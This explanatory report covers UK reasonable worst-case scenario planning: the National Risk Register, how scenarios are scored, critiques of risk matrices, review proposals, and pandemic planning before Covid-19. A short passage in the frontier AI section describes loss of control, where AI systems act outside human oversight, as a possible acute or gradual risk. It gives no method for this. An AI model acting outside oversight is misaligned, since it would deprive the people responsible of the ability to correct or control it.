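# Reasonable worst-case scenario planning in government and its use for frontier AI

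## What a reasonable worst-case scenario is and what governments use it for

A reasonable worst-case scenario (RWCS) is the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving aside highly unlikely extremes. Governments use these scenarios to plan for emergencies. Officials decide how bad a flood, a power failure or an epidemic could reasonably get, then prepare for that. The United Kingdom bases much of its civil emergency planning on this idea and publishes its scenarios in the National Risk Register (NRR), most recently in July 2026. In that edition's pandemic scenario, a disease not yet identified, which the World Health Organization calls "disease X", makes up to half the population ill. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK Government rates the impact as catastrophic, its highest grade, and puts the chance of such an event in the next five years at 5 to 25%.

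The Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning across the British government, gives more detail in *Pandemic*, an earlier online version of the entry. In the scenario, a respiratory disease spreads through the country in one or more waves, and the emergency stage lasts at least nine months. Of those with symptoms, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die, which comes to about 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. The opening part of the government's pandemic strategy, *Introduction and principles (UK wide)*, repeated these totals in March 2026 and put British deaths from Covid-19 at over 200,000. The scenario is about four times as deadly as Covid-19, the country's worst pandemic in a century. Part of the gap is probably because the scenario is "unmitigated", meaning that it does not assume that changes in people's behaviour or government measures would slow the spread.

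The entry lists what the country would need to respond, including disease surveillance, contact tracing, stockpiled protective equipment and plans for managing excess deaths. It does not specify a virus or a date. The list matters more to a planner than the story does, because somebody has to buy, staff or rehearse what is on it.

### Forecasts, likely cases and worst cases

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) describes its reasonable worst-case scenarios as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen", though people often read them as forecasts that can be checked against later events. If the pandemic scenario has at most a 25% chance of occurring over five years, then by the government's own estimate it probably won't occur in that time. The March 2026 strategy calls a future pandemic "a certainty". Both can be true, because some pandemic will come sooner or later,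 but one this severe probably won't come within five years.

Even ministers can blur the difference. In *Climate Change* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis described the risks in the register as "likely to occur over the next two-five years". Taken literally, this is wrong. The register's top likelihood band starts at just 25%, and the UK Government explained in the 2023 edition that it starts so low because all the risks are relatively unlikely.

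The most likely case is what an event such as a pandemic would probably look like if it happened, and it is usually milder than the RWCS. The UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015) gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 additional deaths from pandemic influenza, so a health service that prepared only for the bottom of that range could face more than thirty times as many deaths as it had planned for. Similarly, most power cuts are brief and local, and engineers deal with them without involving central government. National planners still prepare for a failure of the whole electricity network, with water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications failing soon afterwards, even though they consider it highly unlikely.

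The RWCS leaves out the worst imaginable cases, such as a virus that infects nearly everyone and kills one in five of them, even though no law of nature rules them out. What happens could therefore be worse than the scenario. The UK Government acknowledges this in the 2026 guide, which says that the share of people falling ill could be higher or lower than 50%, depending on the pathogen. The UK Health Security Agency, the national public health body, uses a similar method to write scenarios for health hazards alone. In *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), it calls each of them "a considered view of a worst plausible manifestation". "A worst" is more accurate than "the worst" because another group of experts might have drawn the line between the plausible and the extreme somewhere else.

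Governments say they draw a line to keep their preparations proportionate. In 2015, for example, the British government planned to hold enough antiviral medicine to treat 50% of the population, the same share expected to catch the disease in its influenza scenario. A stockpile sized for a mild pandemic would have run out in a severe one. Planning for the worst pandemic anyone could think of would have required enough for everybody, plus other measures in case the drugs didn't work against the virus, with no obvious limit on spending. The RWCS gives the government a figure at which to stop buying. Emergency planners call such a figure a planning assumption, meaning a number or condition taken from the scenario that responders must be ready to meet.

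### From the classified assessment to local plans

The scenarios come from the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document in which the government assesses the most serious risks to the country. Each risk has an owner, normally the department that handles the subject day to day. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the risk owner estimates how likely the scenario is and how much damage it would do, and panels of technical and scientific specialists, each under an independent chair, then review the work. The full assessment finished in autumn 2022 drew on hundreds of experts and some 25,000 pieces of data. Since January 2025, officials have reassessed risks on a rolling basis instead of waiting for the next full round.

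The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Editions before 2023 matched the NSRA only loosely. Since then, the register has followed its structure and content, though the government leaves material out in a few cases for national security or commercial confidentiality. The 2026 edition contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

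An older pair of documents shows some of what outsiders used to miss. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published an internal influenza entry, marked "Official-Sensitive" and assigned to the Department of Health. It describes a pandemic in which up to half the population has symptoms, up to 750,000 people die, and staff absence could reach 20% for two to three weeks at the peak. The public entry of 2015 gives the same figure for symptoms and the same upper figure for deaths, but no figure for absence. An employer planning how to keep a depot or a call centre open would have wanted the absence figure more than the other two.

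In England, 38 local resilience forums bring together each area's police, fire and ambulance services, councils and health bodies. These forums, like their equivalents elsewhere in the UK, use the classified NSRA directly, so they do not have to rely on the public version. Each forum then writes a Community Risk Register for its own area, and priorities vary with local conditions. Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, where some of the land lies below sea level, gives priority to protection against river and coastal floods. Gloucestershire, which has a concentration of technology infrastructure, puts cyber security for local services near the top of its priorities.

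Businesses and charities have no such access, and the NRR exists largely for them. For the pandemic scenario, the government advises companies to review their continuity plans for long staff absences and breaks in international supply chains. Public bodies also use the register, and NHS England told its board in 2026, in *Risk management*, that the NRR guides its assessments of emergency preparedness. The 2023 edition was expressly not for the general public, whom the government addresses through separate campaigns and a website called Prepare.

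Section 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2004) requires listed public bodies to assess the risk of an emergency and maintain plans for it. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. "Category 1" responders, such as the emergency services, have the heaviest duties. "Category 2" responders, such as utilities and transport operators, must cooperate and share information. Central government has no matching duty. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) describes the national arrangements as "non-statutory" and based on ministers answering to Parliament for their departments. A consultation on the Act, which closed in October 2026, asked among other things whether the national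 arrangements should remain non-statutory.

The Act is also the basis for the public register. The Cabinet Office's news release *National Risk Register* (August 2008) announced the first edition and said it was meant to make people aware of the risks and encourage them to think about their own preparedness. Until then the government had kept its national assessment secret. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) observed in *UK National Risk Register* that the greatest threat to national security appeared to be a flu pandemic. That risk is still among the highest in the register eighteen years later, after the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 and Covid-19.

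### Acute risks, chronic risks and common consequences

Every entry in the NRR describes an acute risk, meaning a discrete, time-bound event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous, long-term challenges that do their harm gradually, such as climate change or the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The government removed chronic risks from the register in 2023 to make it easier for emergency planners to use. A fire service can rehearse its response to a wildfire but not to a slow rise in average temperature.

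The UK Government now covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which includes 26 risks in areas ranging from security and technology to the economy. The boundary between chronic and acute risks is not sharp. Climate change is a chronic risk, but it makes heatwaves more likely, and a heatwave is an acute risk that belongs in the register. Whenever the government updates the NSRA, each risk owner must therefore show how chronic risks, including those from artificial intelligence, contribute to the acute event and make it worse.

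Because no list of acute risks can be complete, officials choose scenarios for the NSRA that together represent the range of things that could go wrong. They then look for common consequences, which are effects that many risks share, such as mass illness or the loss of power. Responders can plan for these whatever the cause. For example, a town may lose its drinking water because a main bursts or because somebody attacks the water company's computers. The repairs require quite different skills, but in both cases the hospital needs tankers and bottled water the same day.

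This makes the choice of any single scenario less important. Planners who write an entry about a burst main, and then face a cyber attack, have still prepared for much of what follows. They need to get the effect roughly right: how many people lose a supply or service, which one, and for how long.

### The same method and frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An AI incident is an event where an AI system's behaviour or use causes or nearly causes serious harm. The most serious kind under discussion is loss of control, where AI systems act outside human oversight and control is hard or impossible to regain.

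Loss of control could be an acute or a chronic risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a paper that traces how six kinds of AI catastrophe might unfold, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The sudden form looks like an acute risk, and a department could in principle write an RWCS for it as it would for a dam failure. The gradual form has no obvious start, so there may be no point at which anyone would declare an emergency.

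Planners for older hazards can draw on historical records. The UK has been through six major pandemics since the start of the twentieth century. The North Sea surge of January 1953 killed 307 people on the east coast of England, and many lesser coastal floods have followed. These records do not settle what the reasonable worst case is, but they give experts evidence to argue from. The hazards also change slowly enough that an estimate made this year will still be usable in five years. For deliberate attacks, the government uses a two-year period because malicious threats change faster than natural ones. Frontier AI has a much shorter record of accidents than any of these hazards, and its capabilities change substantially within two years. It is therefore unclear whether a method built for floods and influenza can produce an AI scenario that is severe enough to be worth preparing for and still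 credible to the people who must pay for the preparations.

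## How a scenario is chosen, bounded and scored

A reasonable worst-case scenario begins as a proposal from a department. Each department watches for hazards in its own field, and if it wants to add a risk to the NSRA or change an existing one, it sends the Cabinet Office its reasons and evidence. The evidence might be a lesson from a recent emergency or exercise, new research, or a sign that an attacker has become more capable. A cross-government steering group then considers whether the scenario would have consequences that no other entry covers, whether it is much more likely than existing entries with similar consequences, and how adding it would affect emergency planning.

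The Cabinet Office wrote these rules before it overhauled the assessment in 2022. The overhaul changed the timescales and some of the measures, but the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* says the fundamentals stayed the same.

### Getting into the assessment

To be included, a risk must count as an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or seriously threaten national security. It must also do enough damage. The Cabinet Office scores harm under several headings, and will probably leave out a risk that scores zero under many of them. Each scenario should represent a whole type of risk.

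To pass the likelihood test, an event must have a credible possibility of happening within two years. For accidents and natural hazards, this generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year. For attacks, which have no numerical threshold, the department needs credible evidence that somebody has both the intent and the capability to carry out the attack, and that the country is vulnerable to it.

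A chance of 1 in 100,000 a year is a very low threshold, since an event that rare has about a 0.1% chance of happening in a century. The Cabinet Office's guidance to departments wrongly gave the percentage as 0.00001% instead of 0.001%. A department using that figure would have included risks a hundred times rarer than the rule intended.

The Cabinet Office keeps a list of rejected risks and looks at them again later. It can reject a risk on any of five grounds:

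- The harm would not be enough to challenge central government.
- The chance of the scenario is below 1 in 100,000.
- A more likely risk already has a similar impact.
- The description is so specific that officials cannot complete parts of the assessment.
- There is too little evidence to assess the risk at all.

Officials understandably want to leave out risks they have too little evidence to assess, since nobody can score an event they can't describe. But if they do, a planner who sees only the finished list cannot tell whether a risk is missing because it is unlikely or because nobody knows how likely it is. The problem is worst for hazards with little or no history, including frontier AI.

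The likelihood test applies to the scenario, not to the hazard in general. A department could describe a flood that drowns fifty people or one that drowns fifty thousand, and perhaps only the smaller flood would be likely enough to pass. How severe the department makes the scenario therefore partly determines whether the risk is included.

### Writing the scenario and checking it

The department that owns the risk writes the scenario. The Cabinet Office asks for one that is "challenging yet plausible" and based on intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. It wants every department to use this standard so that the NSRA does not compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others.

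The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the report of a committee that examined national risk planning during the Covid-19 pandemic, calls the reasonable worst-case scenario a subjective judgement. According to the report, the department chooses a point between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one.

The Cabinet Office encourages departments to consult their chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies, outside academics and the companies that run critical infrastructure when choosing a scenario. Before 2022, ten expert groups, on subjects ranging from cyber attacks to behavioural science, also reviewed the risks that spanned the most areas of government. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser and committees that include ministers then signed off the whole assessment.

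The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) lists the tasks of expert reviewers, which include adding to or clarifying the department's information, pointing out uncertainty, and helping to resolve inconsistencies in the impact scores. The list does not mention checking that different departments have chosen equally extreme scenarios, although the scores depend heavily on that choice.

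### Scoring likelihood

The department next estimates the chance that its scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious risks. The Cabinet Office converts this estimate into a score from 1 to 5. In the table below, the second column gives the probability bands in the July 2026 register and the other two convert them into yearly terms.

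| Score | Chance over the whole period | Yearly chance, five-year period | Yearly chance, two-year period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.04% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 5.6% | over 13.4% |

The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year. If the chance over $n$ years is $P$, the yearly chance is $1-(1-P)^{1/n}$. The top of band 4, which is 25% over five years, converts to $1-0.75^{1/5}$, or about 5.6% a year. Dividing 25% by five gives 5%, which is slightly too low because some five-year periods would contain more than one event.

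Each band starts five times higher than the one before. The House of Lords committee described the steps as tenfold, which doesn't match the bands the government has published. Scores for malicious and other risks are not quite comparable, although the Cabinet Office says that the common scale allows "like-for-like comparison" between them. A flood and a terrorist attack with the same score do not have the same chance of happening next year, because officials assess floods over five years and attacks over two. Under the bands in the table, an attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3. If the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be nearly 10% and it would score 4.

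Comparing editions of the register can also mislead. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a review the Cabinet Office commissioned from the academy in 2021, reproduces the 2020 register's matrix. Its percentage bands were the same as now, but they referred to the chance in a single year. A natural hazard with a constant 2% yearly chance would have scored 3 in 2020. It would now score 4, because its chance over five years is 9.6%.

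Departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. They then convert the result into a percentage using a standard scale on which British intelligence analysts match words such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability. Sir Patrick Vallance, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Lords committee that the difference between the two methods could skew planning and funding.

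### Scoring impact

The NSRA measures harm on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Most contain several indicators, such as deaths, people in need of shelter, or disruption to transport. The department fills in a spreadsheet, and each indicator gets a score from 0 to 5 that reflects the scope, scale and duration of the harm.

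The 2020 register gave indicative figures for each level, which the Royal Academy of Engineering reproduces. The lowest level covers 1 to 8 deaths, the next three cover 9 to 40, 41 to 200 and 201 to 1,000, and the highest covers more than 1,000. For economic cost, the lowest level is below £10 million and the highest is above £10 billion.

The thresholds for deaths rise about fivefold at each level and those for money tenfold. If equal levels are meant to be equally bad, the implied value of a life rises from about £1.1 million at the bottom of the second level, where 9 deaths correspond to £10 million, to roughly £10 million at the bottom of the highest. It seems unlikely that anyone intended this. The more serious problem is that the highest level has no upper limit, so the 840,000 deaths in the current pandemic scenario would get the same score for deaths as an accident that killed 1,100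 people.

The Cabinet Office then has to combine the scores on seven dimensions into one number. Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Lords committee that averaging them, as the government then did, was not meaningful. For example, a poison gas release that scored 5 for human welfare and 1 on each of the other six dimensions would average 1.6, so a mass killing would be rated as a minor incident. The UK Government now describes the overall score as "driven by the most severe consequences". That should keep the gas release near the top, although the 2026 guide does not give a formula.

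Scores can also change because officials have studied a risk more closely. In 2026, the government raised the impact of a water infrastructure failure to 5, the highest score, after further analysis showed much more serious effects on essential services than it had expected. Because of this kind of uncertainty, the Cabinet Office gives each score a confidence rating and draws lines on the chart to show how far the true position might be from the plotted dot.

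### What "reasonable" means on a curve

Most hazards can occur at many levels of severity, and a single scenario shows only one. An exceedance curve covers the whole range. For each level of harm, it gives the exceedance probability, which is the chance that an event at least that bad will occur within a stated period. With harm on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical, the curve starts high because small events are common, and falls towards zero as harm increases because disasters are rare.

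Take leaks of toxic gas from factories. The probabilities below are invented, and the impact scores use the 2020 levels for deaths.

| Deaths (at least) | Chance in one year | Chance in five years | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 5 | 1 |
| 30 | 5% | 23% | 4 | 2 |
| 150 | 1% | 4.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 800 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1 | 5 |

Every row describes the same hazard and clears the threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year. A department asked for the "reasonable" worst case has to pick one. A scenario with five deaths is hardly challenging, and officials might dismiss one with 5,000 as too extreme. They could defend either 150 or 800. The curve is equally accurate at both points, so the choice depends on how much risk the government is willing to leave uncovered.

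Suppose a second department is responsible for collapses of crowded buildings, and the curve for collapses is the same as the one for gas leaks. The first department chooses the leak that kills 150 people, and the second chooses the collapse that kills 800. On the matrix, the gas leak scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact, while the building collapse scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact. The two hazards are identical, but a minister would conclude that collapses are rarer and deadlier than gas leaks because the officials chose different points on the curve.

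The register has contained something like this. The House of Lords committee noted that the 2017 edition gave pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases the same likelihood score, 4 out of 5. The influenza scenario had up to 750,000 deaths, and the emerging disease scenario had up to 100. The curves for these two hazards surely differ, but it is hard to believe that they differ by that much. Covid-19, an emerging infectious disease, went on to kill more than 200,000 people in Britain.

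The Cabinet Office's rules set a minimum probability but no common target, so departments must judge how severe to make each scenario. Impacts would be comparable if every department used the same exceedance probability, such as the event with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in a year. But all the risks would then fall in the same likelihood column, reducing the matrix to a ranked list. The rule would also work badly for hazards such as nuclear accidents, where the event with a 1% yearly chance may be trivial and the one with a 0.01% chance terrible. For terrorism and sabotage, nobody has a reliable curve relating severity to probability.

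The position of the dot also depends on whether the likelihood refers to the exact scenario or to anything at least as bad. The Royal Academy of Engineering points out that a detailed scenario may be almost certain never to happen in exactly that form. A department that estimated the chance of a chlorine leak at a named factory on a windy night would get a far smaller number than one that estimated the chance of any leak at least as deadly. The position depends too on whether the department counts existing defences. A storm surge does much less damage if it meets a working flood barrier, so the Academy wants departments to state which protections they have assumed.

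A single scenario also leaves out the rest of the curve. If the department responsible for gas leaks publishes only the 800-death scenario, with its 0.5% chance over five years, readers won't see the 23% chance of a leak that kills 30 people or more, which the local hospital is much more likely to face.

### The matrix and its critics

The Cabinet Office plots each scenario on a grid of likelihood against impact. A scenario's position can affect how officials plan for it. Under the pre-2022 rules, officials divided the grid into coloured zones. Risks in the red zone were likely to need their own plans, while officials relied on generic plans for common consequences to cover risks of limited or moderate impact.

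*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 paper by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, showed mathematically that a typical grid of this kind can correctly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can rate the smaller of two risks as the larger. For risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises, relying on the matrix can be worse than choosing at random. National registers contain many such risks, since a catastrophe is usually less likely than a minor accident.

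The British bands are open to the same objection. One risk might have a 6% chance over five years of killing 210 people, and another a 24% chance of killing 200. The matrix gives both a likelihood score of 4, but it gives the first an impact score of 4 and the second only 3, because the boundary lies between 200 and 201 deaths. The first therefore looks worse, even though multiplying probability by deaths gives about 13 expected deaths for the first and 48 for the second. A government might reasonably care about things other than expected deaths, but it would be hard to justify worrying more about the first risk.

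Defenders of matrices usually argue that they help people talk to each other. A flood specialist and a counter-terrorism official do very different work, but when they use the same matrix, both must answer the same questions about how likely their event is and whom it would hurt. The Cabinet Office says its scoring scale is partly meant to help people visualise risk. The scale's bands widen at each step because an ordinary chart could not show a 0.1% chance and a 30% chance, or ten deaths and a hundred thousand, side by side.

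This defence is persuasive as long as nobody uses the matrix to allocate money. The UK Government makes a stronger claim in its 2026 guide, where it says the consistent approach lets planners and businesses "compare different threats accurately" and set priorities. Vallance warned the House of Lords committee that decision makers should not read directly from the matrix how much attention a risk deserves. The committee found that the likelihood of some risks is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Since the likelihood bands rise fivefold, an error of that size could move a risk by one or two columns.

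Other witnesses complained that low likelihood scores can lead people to overlook terrible events. The biosecurity specialist Piers Millett said that people "get caught up in the likelihood" and forget that some very rare events are too damaging to ignore. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and the risk communication specialist Alexandra Freeman suggested starting with the immediate effects of a disruption instead of its cause.

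Single scenarios are also poor at showing how one failure leads to another. The NSRA scored only single events, not combinations. Jim Hall, an infrastructure researcher, told the committee that 40% of the electricity failures his team had tested caused failures in other infrastructure. He also said that 15% of English homes were at risk of flooding, while 60% depended on infrastructure that was itself at risk. A register that counted only flooded homes would leave out most of the people who lose power or water.

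### The Academy's alternative

The Cabinet Office knew of some of these problems when it commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering's *NSRA Methodology Review*. The review lists the questions officials asked: what could replace the reasonable worst case, how to keep scenarios consistent across very different risks, and whether each risk should have one scenario or several. The reviewers consulted more than 130 people and organisations that used or contributed to the assessment, and compiled 17 case studies, mainly of how other organisations deal with uncertainty.

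Several of the case studies avoid picking one point on a curve. The plan to protect the Thames Estuary from tidal floods over the next century covers several possible climates and sets trigger points at which the authorities must act or review the plan. Britain's electricity system operator publishes four scenarios for energy supply and demand instead of one. Chemical plants assess what could go wrong regardless of the cause, so the same safeguards should work whether an accident starts with a hurricane or a broken part. But none of these organisations has to compare a pandemic with a terrorist attack, so their methods don't transfer directly to a national register.

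The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended planning for a range of scenarios for each risk, including the reasonable worst case, to explore uncertainty and find out what extra planning the other scenarios would need. It also wanted officials to challenge the existing method's underlying assumption that a country ready for the worst case will also cope with milder and more likely versions. This is often true of stockpiles and capacity. For example, a hospital with enough beds for 800 casualties has enough for 30. It is less true when the milder event needs a different response. A short power cut requires engineers and spare parts, while a national shutdown lasting days requires fuel rationing and a way to reach people whose phones no longer work.

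The Academy also recommended giving likelihood less weight. Its most radical proposal was a matrix that compares impact with preparedness. Officials would first build several scenarios for a risk and work out the range of harm. They would then assess how well the country could prevent, withstand and recover from that harm. They would look at common consequences across the whole of government, and at the special features of each risk within the responsible department. Risks with high impact and low preparedness would get attention first. The Academy tried this on a flooding scenario with a group that included staff from the environment department and the Environment Agency.

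Plotting preparedness instead of likelihood would let the chart show progress. Buying flood barriers makes a town better prepared, so its flood risk should move across the new chart. It would not move on a chart of likelihood, because barriers don't change the chance of rain. The new matrix would also spare officials from inventing probabilities for events that have never happened.

But a government that ignores likelihood has no obvious way to decide how much preparation is enough. Many different events could kill a hundred thousand people, and it cannot prepare fully for all of them. The Academy accepted part of this objection, writing that likelihood remains useful for natural hazards and relevant where a country can't expand its response quickly. It also warned that funders might neglect risks that already had good plans, including likely ones. The proposed chart would show how prepared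 a country is, which the existing matrix does not, but it cannot show whether that preparation is worth the money. It therefore works better as an addition to the matrix than as a replacement.

### The Lords committee and methods abroad

The House of Lords committee reached similar conclusions after hearing from 85 witnesses. It proposed turning the NSRA into a "National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment" built around common consequences, with a shorter list of very severe risks that need special plans. Officials would keep the likelihood matrix and add one comparing impact with vulnerability. The committee also wanted several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, and some in which one failure sets off others. It asked for the assessment to look five years ahead, with an additional 15-year view for chronic, unlikely or especially serious risks.

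The committee recommended grouping risks by a system that the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn devised. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variants of it. Renn looks at nine properties of a risk, including how uncertain the estimates are, whether the damage is reversible and how long it takes to appear. He sorts risks into six classes named after figures from Greek mythology. Nuclear power stations belong to the "Damocles" class, where disaster would be severe but is improbable. Floods and earthquakes are "Cyclops" risks, because experts know the impact would be high but are unsure of the likelihood. In the "Pythia" class, which includes human interventions in ecosystems, both the impact and the likelihood are highly uncertain.

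Planners can use Renn's classes to judge how far to trust the severity they choose for a scenario, but not to decide how severe it should be. For a single worst case of a Cyclops risk, the impact estimate is fairly reliable but the likelihood is doubtful. For a Pythia risk, both estimates are close to guesses, but the British matrix would still show them as a dot, with long uncertainty lines around it.

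Norway's civil protection directorate shows more of its reasoning. Its 2019 analysis of crisis scenarios used "bow tie" diagrams, which the Royal Academy of Engineering included among its case studies. Each diagram puts the event at the knot, with its possible causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The directorate showed what set the event off, which effects followed and which vulnerabilities made them worse, and it judged the uncertainty of both the event and its consequences. A scenario's severity depends on which trigger the analysts choose and how many safeguards they assume will fail. These choices are still judgements, but a reader can find the assumption that made the scenario so bad and dispute it, which is much harder for a British reader who sees only an impact score of 4.

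### What the government changed

In its March 2022 reply to the committee, *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, the UK government promised to use more than one scenario for a risk where this would reduce uncertainty and where the impacts and the response would differ. It extended the assessment period to as much as five years for suitable risks but kept two years for malicious ones. It also promised the rolling updates and the separate assessment of chronic risks that officials have since introduced. It promised only to consider the value of a vulnerability-based approach and to give "due consideration" to Renn's classes.

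The 2022 assessment put much of this into effect. The Cabinet Office also added an indicator for the government's ability to deliver services, a lesson from Covid-19. But the 2026 register still plots likelihood against impact. It has not replaced that matrix with a judgement of how ready the country is for each risk, which was the central proposal of both reviews.

The extra scenarios have not done much to solve the problem of the curve either. Flooding, for instance, has separate entries for floods from the sea, from rivers and from surface water, which makes sense because they need different responses. But the entries cover different kinds of flood rather than different sizes of the same flood, and each still has one reasonable worst case that somebody had to choose. For pandemics, the Cabinet Office replaced a scenario modelled on influenza with a more generic one, meant to reflect a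 wider range of diseases.

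## How pandemic planning turned a scenario into numbers, and what Covid-19 showed

Until 2022, the British government's worst case for a pandemic was a severe strain of influenza. Officials described it with a few percentages, and planners multiplied these by the population to work out how many hospital beds, mortuary places and spare staff the country would need. Covid-19 was the first severe test of plans made this way.

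Heather Hallett, a retired judge, has led the public inquiry into the pandemic. Her *Module 1 report* (2024) set out the official figures and concluded that the UK had been "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency, let alone Covid-19.

### From percentages to deaths, beds and absences

In its 2011 influenza strategy, the Department of Health assumed that half the population would have symptoms. Of those people, 1 to 4% would need hospital care and 2.5% would die if there was no effective treatment. The UK had about 67 million people in 2020, so the calculation runs:

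- People with symptoms: 67 million × 50% = 33.5 million.
- Hospital patients: 33.5 million × 1 to 4% = 335,000 to 1.34 million.
- Deaths: 33.5 million × 2.5% = 837,500.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) extends this calculation to critical care in the influenza scenario it published in June 2026. It assumes that a quarter of hospital patients need the highest level of critical care, such as mechanical ventilation. If 4% of the sick go to hospital, 335,000 patients would need that level of care.

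The death toll in the classified assessments rose from 750,000 in 2016 to 820,000 in 2019, probably because officials used a larger population figure, not because they assumed a more severe disease. In 2016 they took half the population to be 30 million people, and 2.5% of that is 750,000. In 2019 they used 32.8 million, which gives 820,000 at the same rate.

Mortuary managers need to know the worst week as well as the total. The 2011 strategy asked planners to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks, which is 5,000 to 7,500 deaths a day at the peak. If all 837,500 deaths in the full worst case came in a single wave of the same shape, the peak would be about 20,000 a day. Two equal waves would each peak at half that. The planning assumption for deaths was therefore much less demanding than the full worst case.

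Staff absence is harder to calculate because people recover and come back. In the internal influenza entry, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published, officials put peak absence at up to 20% and expected up to half the workforce to take time off at some stage because they were sick or caring for somebody who was. Suppose a depot employs 1,000 people, 500 take time off during one wave, and half of those absences begin in the three worst weeks. If each absence lasts two weeks, about 167 people, or 17% of staff, are away at the peak. If each lasts one week, about 8% are away.

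In UKHSA's newer scenario, 95 million working days are lost over two years. But if a fifth of the country's roughly 34 million workers were off work for two to three weeks at the peak, that alone would account for 68 to 102 million days. Either the newer scenario has a lower peak or one of the official figures is wrong.

Officials seem to have taken less care over likelihood. When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in July 2018, Clara Swinson, a senior official in his department, sent him a note on pandemic influenza. She put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and gave 750,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case. A 3% yearly chance is about 14% over five years, but it covers all influenza pandemics, including those that kill fewer than 750,000 people. An independent report that the UK Government published for future chief medical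 officers counts the pandemics of the 1950s and 1960s among the less severe ones. If only one of the three was comparable with the scenario, the yearly chance of a pandemic that severe would be nearer 1%.

### A second, much smaller disease

The classified assessments had only one other scenario for human infectious disease, an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza. Hallett compared the two scenarios.

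| Assessment | Influenza: people ill | Influenza: deaths | New disease: people ill | New disease: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 50% of the population | 750,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 30 million | 750,000 | 2,000–10,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 32.8 million | 820,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

The new disease killed about one in ten of the people who fell ill, a far higher rate than influenza, but influenza made 16,400 times as many people ill in the 2019 version. Officials had modelled the new disease on SARS, a coronavirus that spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003 but caused only one confirmed infection in the UK. Their expert advisers had called such an outbreak likely, but warned in 2013 that they could not estimate its likelihood or impact beyond that.

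The gap between the two death tolls also came from different assumptions about the response. In 2019, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would control the new disease, so the figure of 200 deaths was an estimate for a successful response. They left all countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because the effects were hard to predict, so the figure of 820,000 was an estimate for no response. A reader who compared the two figures would probably have concluded that only influenza could cause a catastrophe.

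The government matched its preparations for the new disease to the scale of the scenario. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, NHS England commissioned four centres for airborne diseases of this kind, with two beds each. The national risk assessments repeatedly mentioned a contingency plan for SARS, but when Hallett asked for it, she received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

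Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios. It was new, like SARS, and it spread like influenza.

### What the influenza plans left out

The 2011 strategy was the only UK-wide plan for a pandemic. Its premise was that containing a new virus, either abroad or on arrival, would almost certainly be impossible. Ministers would encourage healthy people to carry on with their lives and would rely on them to follow advice voluntarily. The government therefore prepared mainly to treat the sick and keep services running.

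In October 2016, more than 950 people from national and local government, the health service and prisons spent three days rehearsing a response to an influenza pandemic. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2023) classes this as a "command post exercise", in which leaders practise decisions without moving any patients. Participants held four simulated meetings of COBR, the centre from which ministers manage national emergencies. The exercise started in the seventh week of the pandemic, which was too late to practise stopping the virus. In the scenario, the pandemic had affected up to half the population and would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

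Cygnus showed that Britain wasn't ready even for the disease it had chosen to plan for. The organisers found that hospitals, social care and mortuaries could not expand enough, and that the country's plans were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Only eight of 42 local resilience forums took part. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not obtain the report until 2020, after another organisation went to court.

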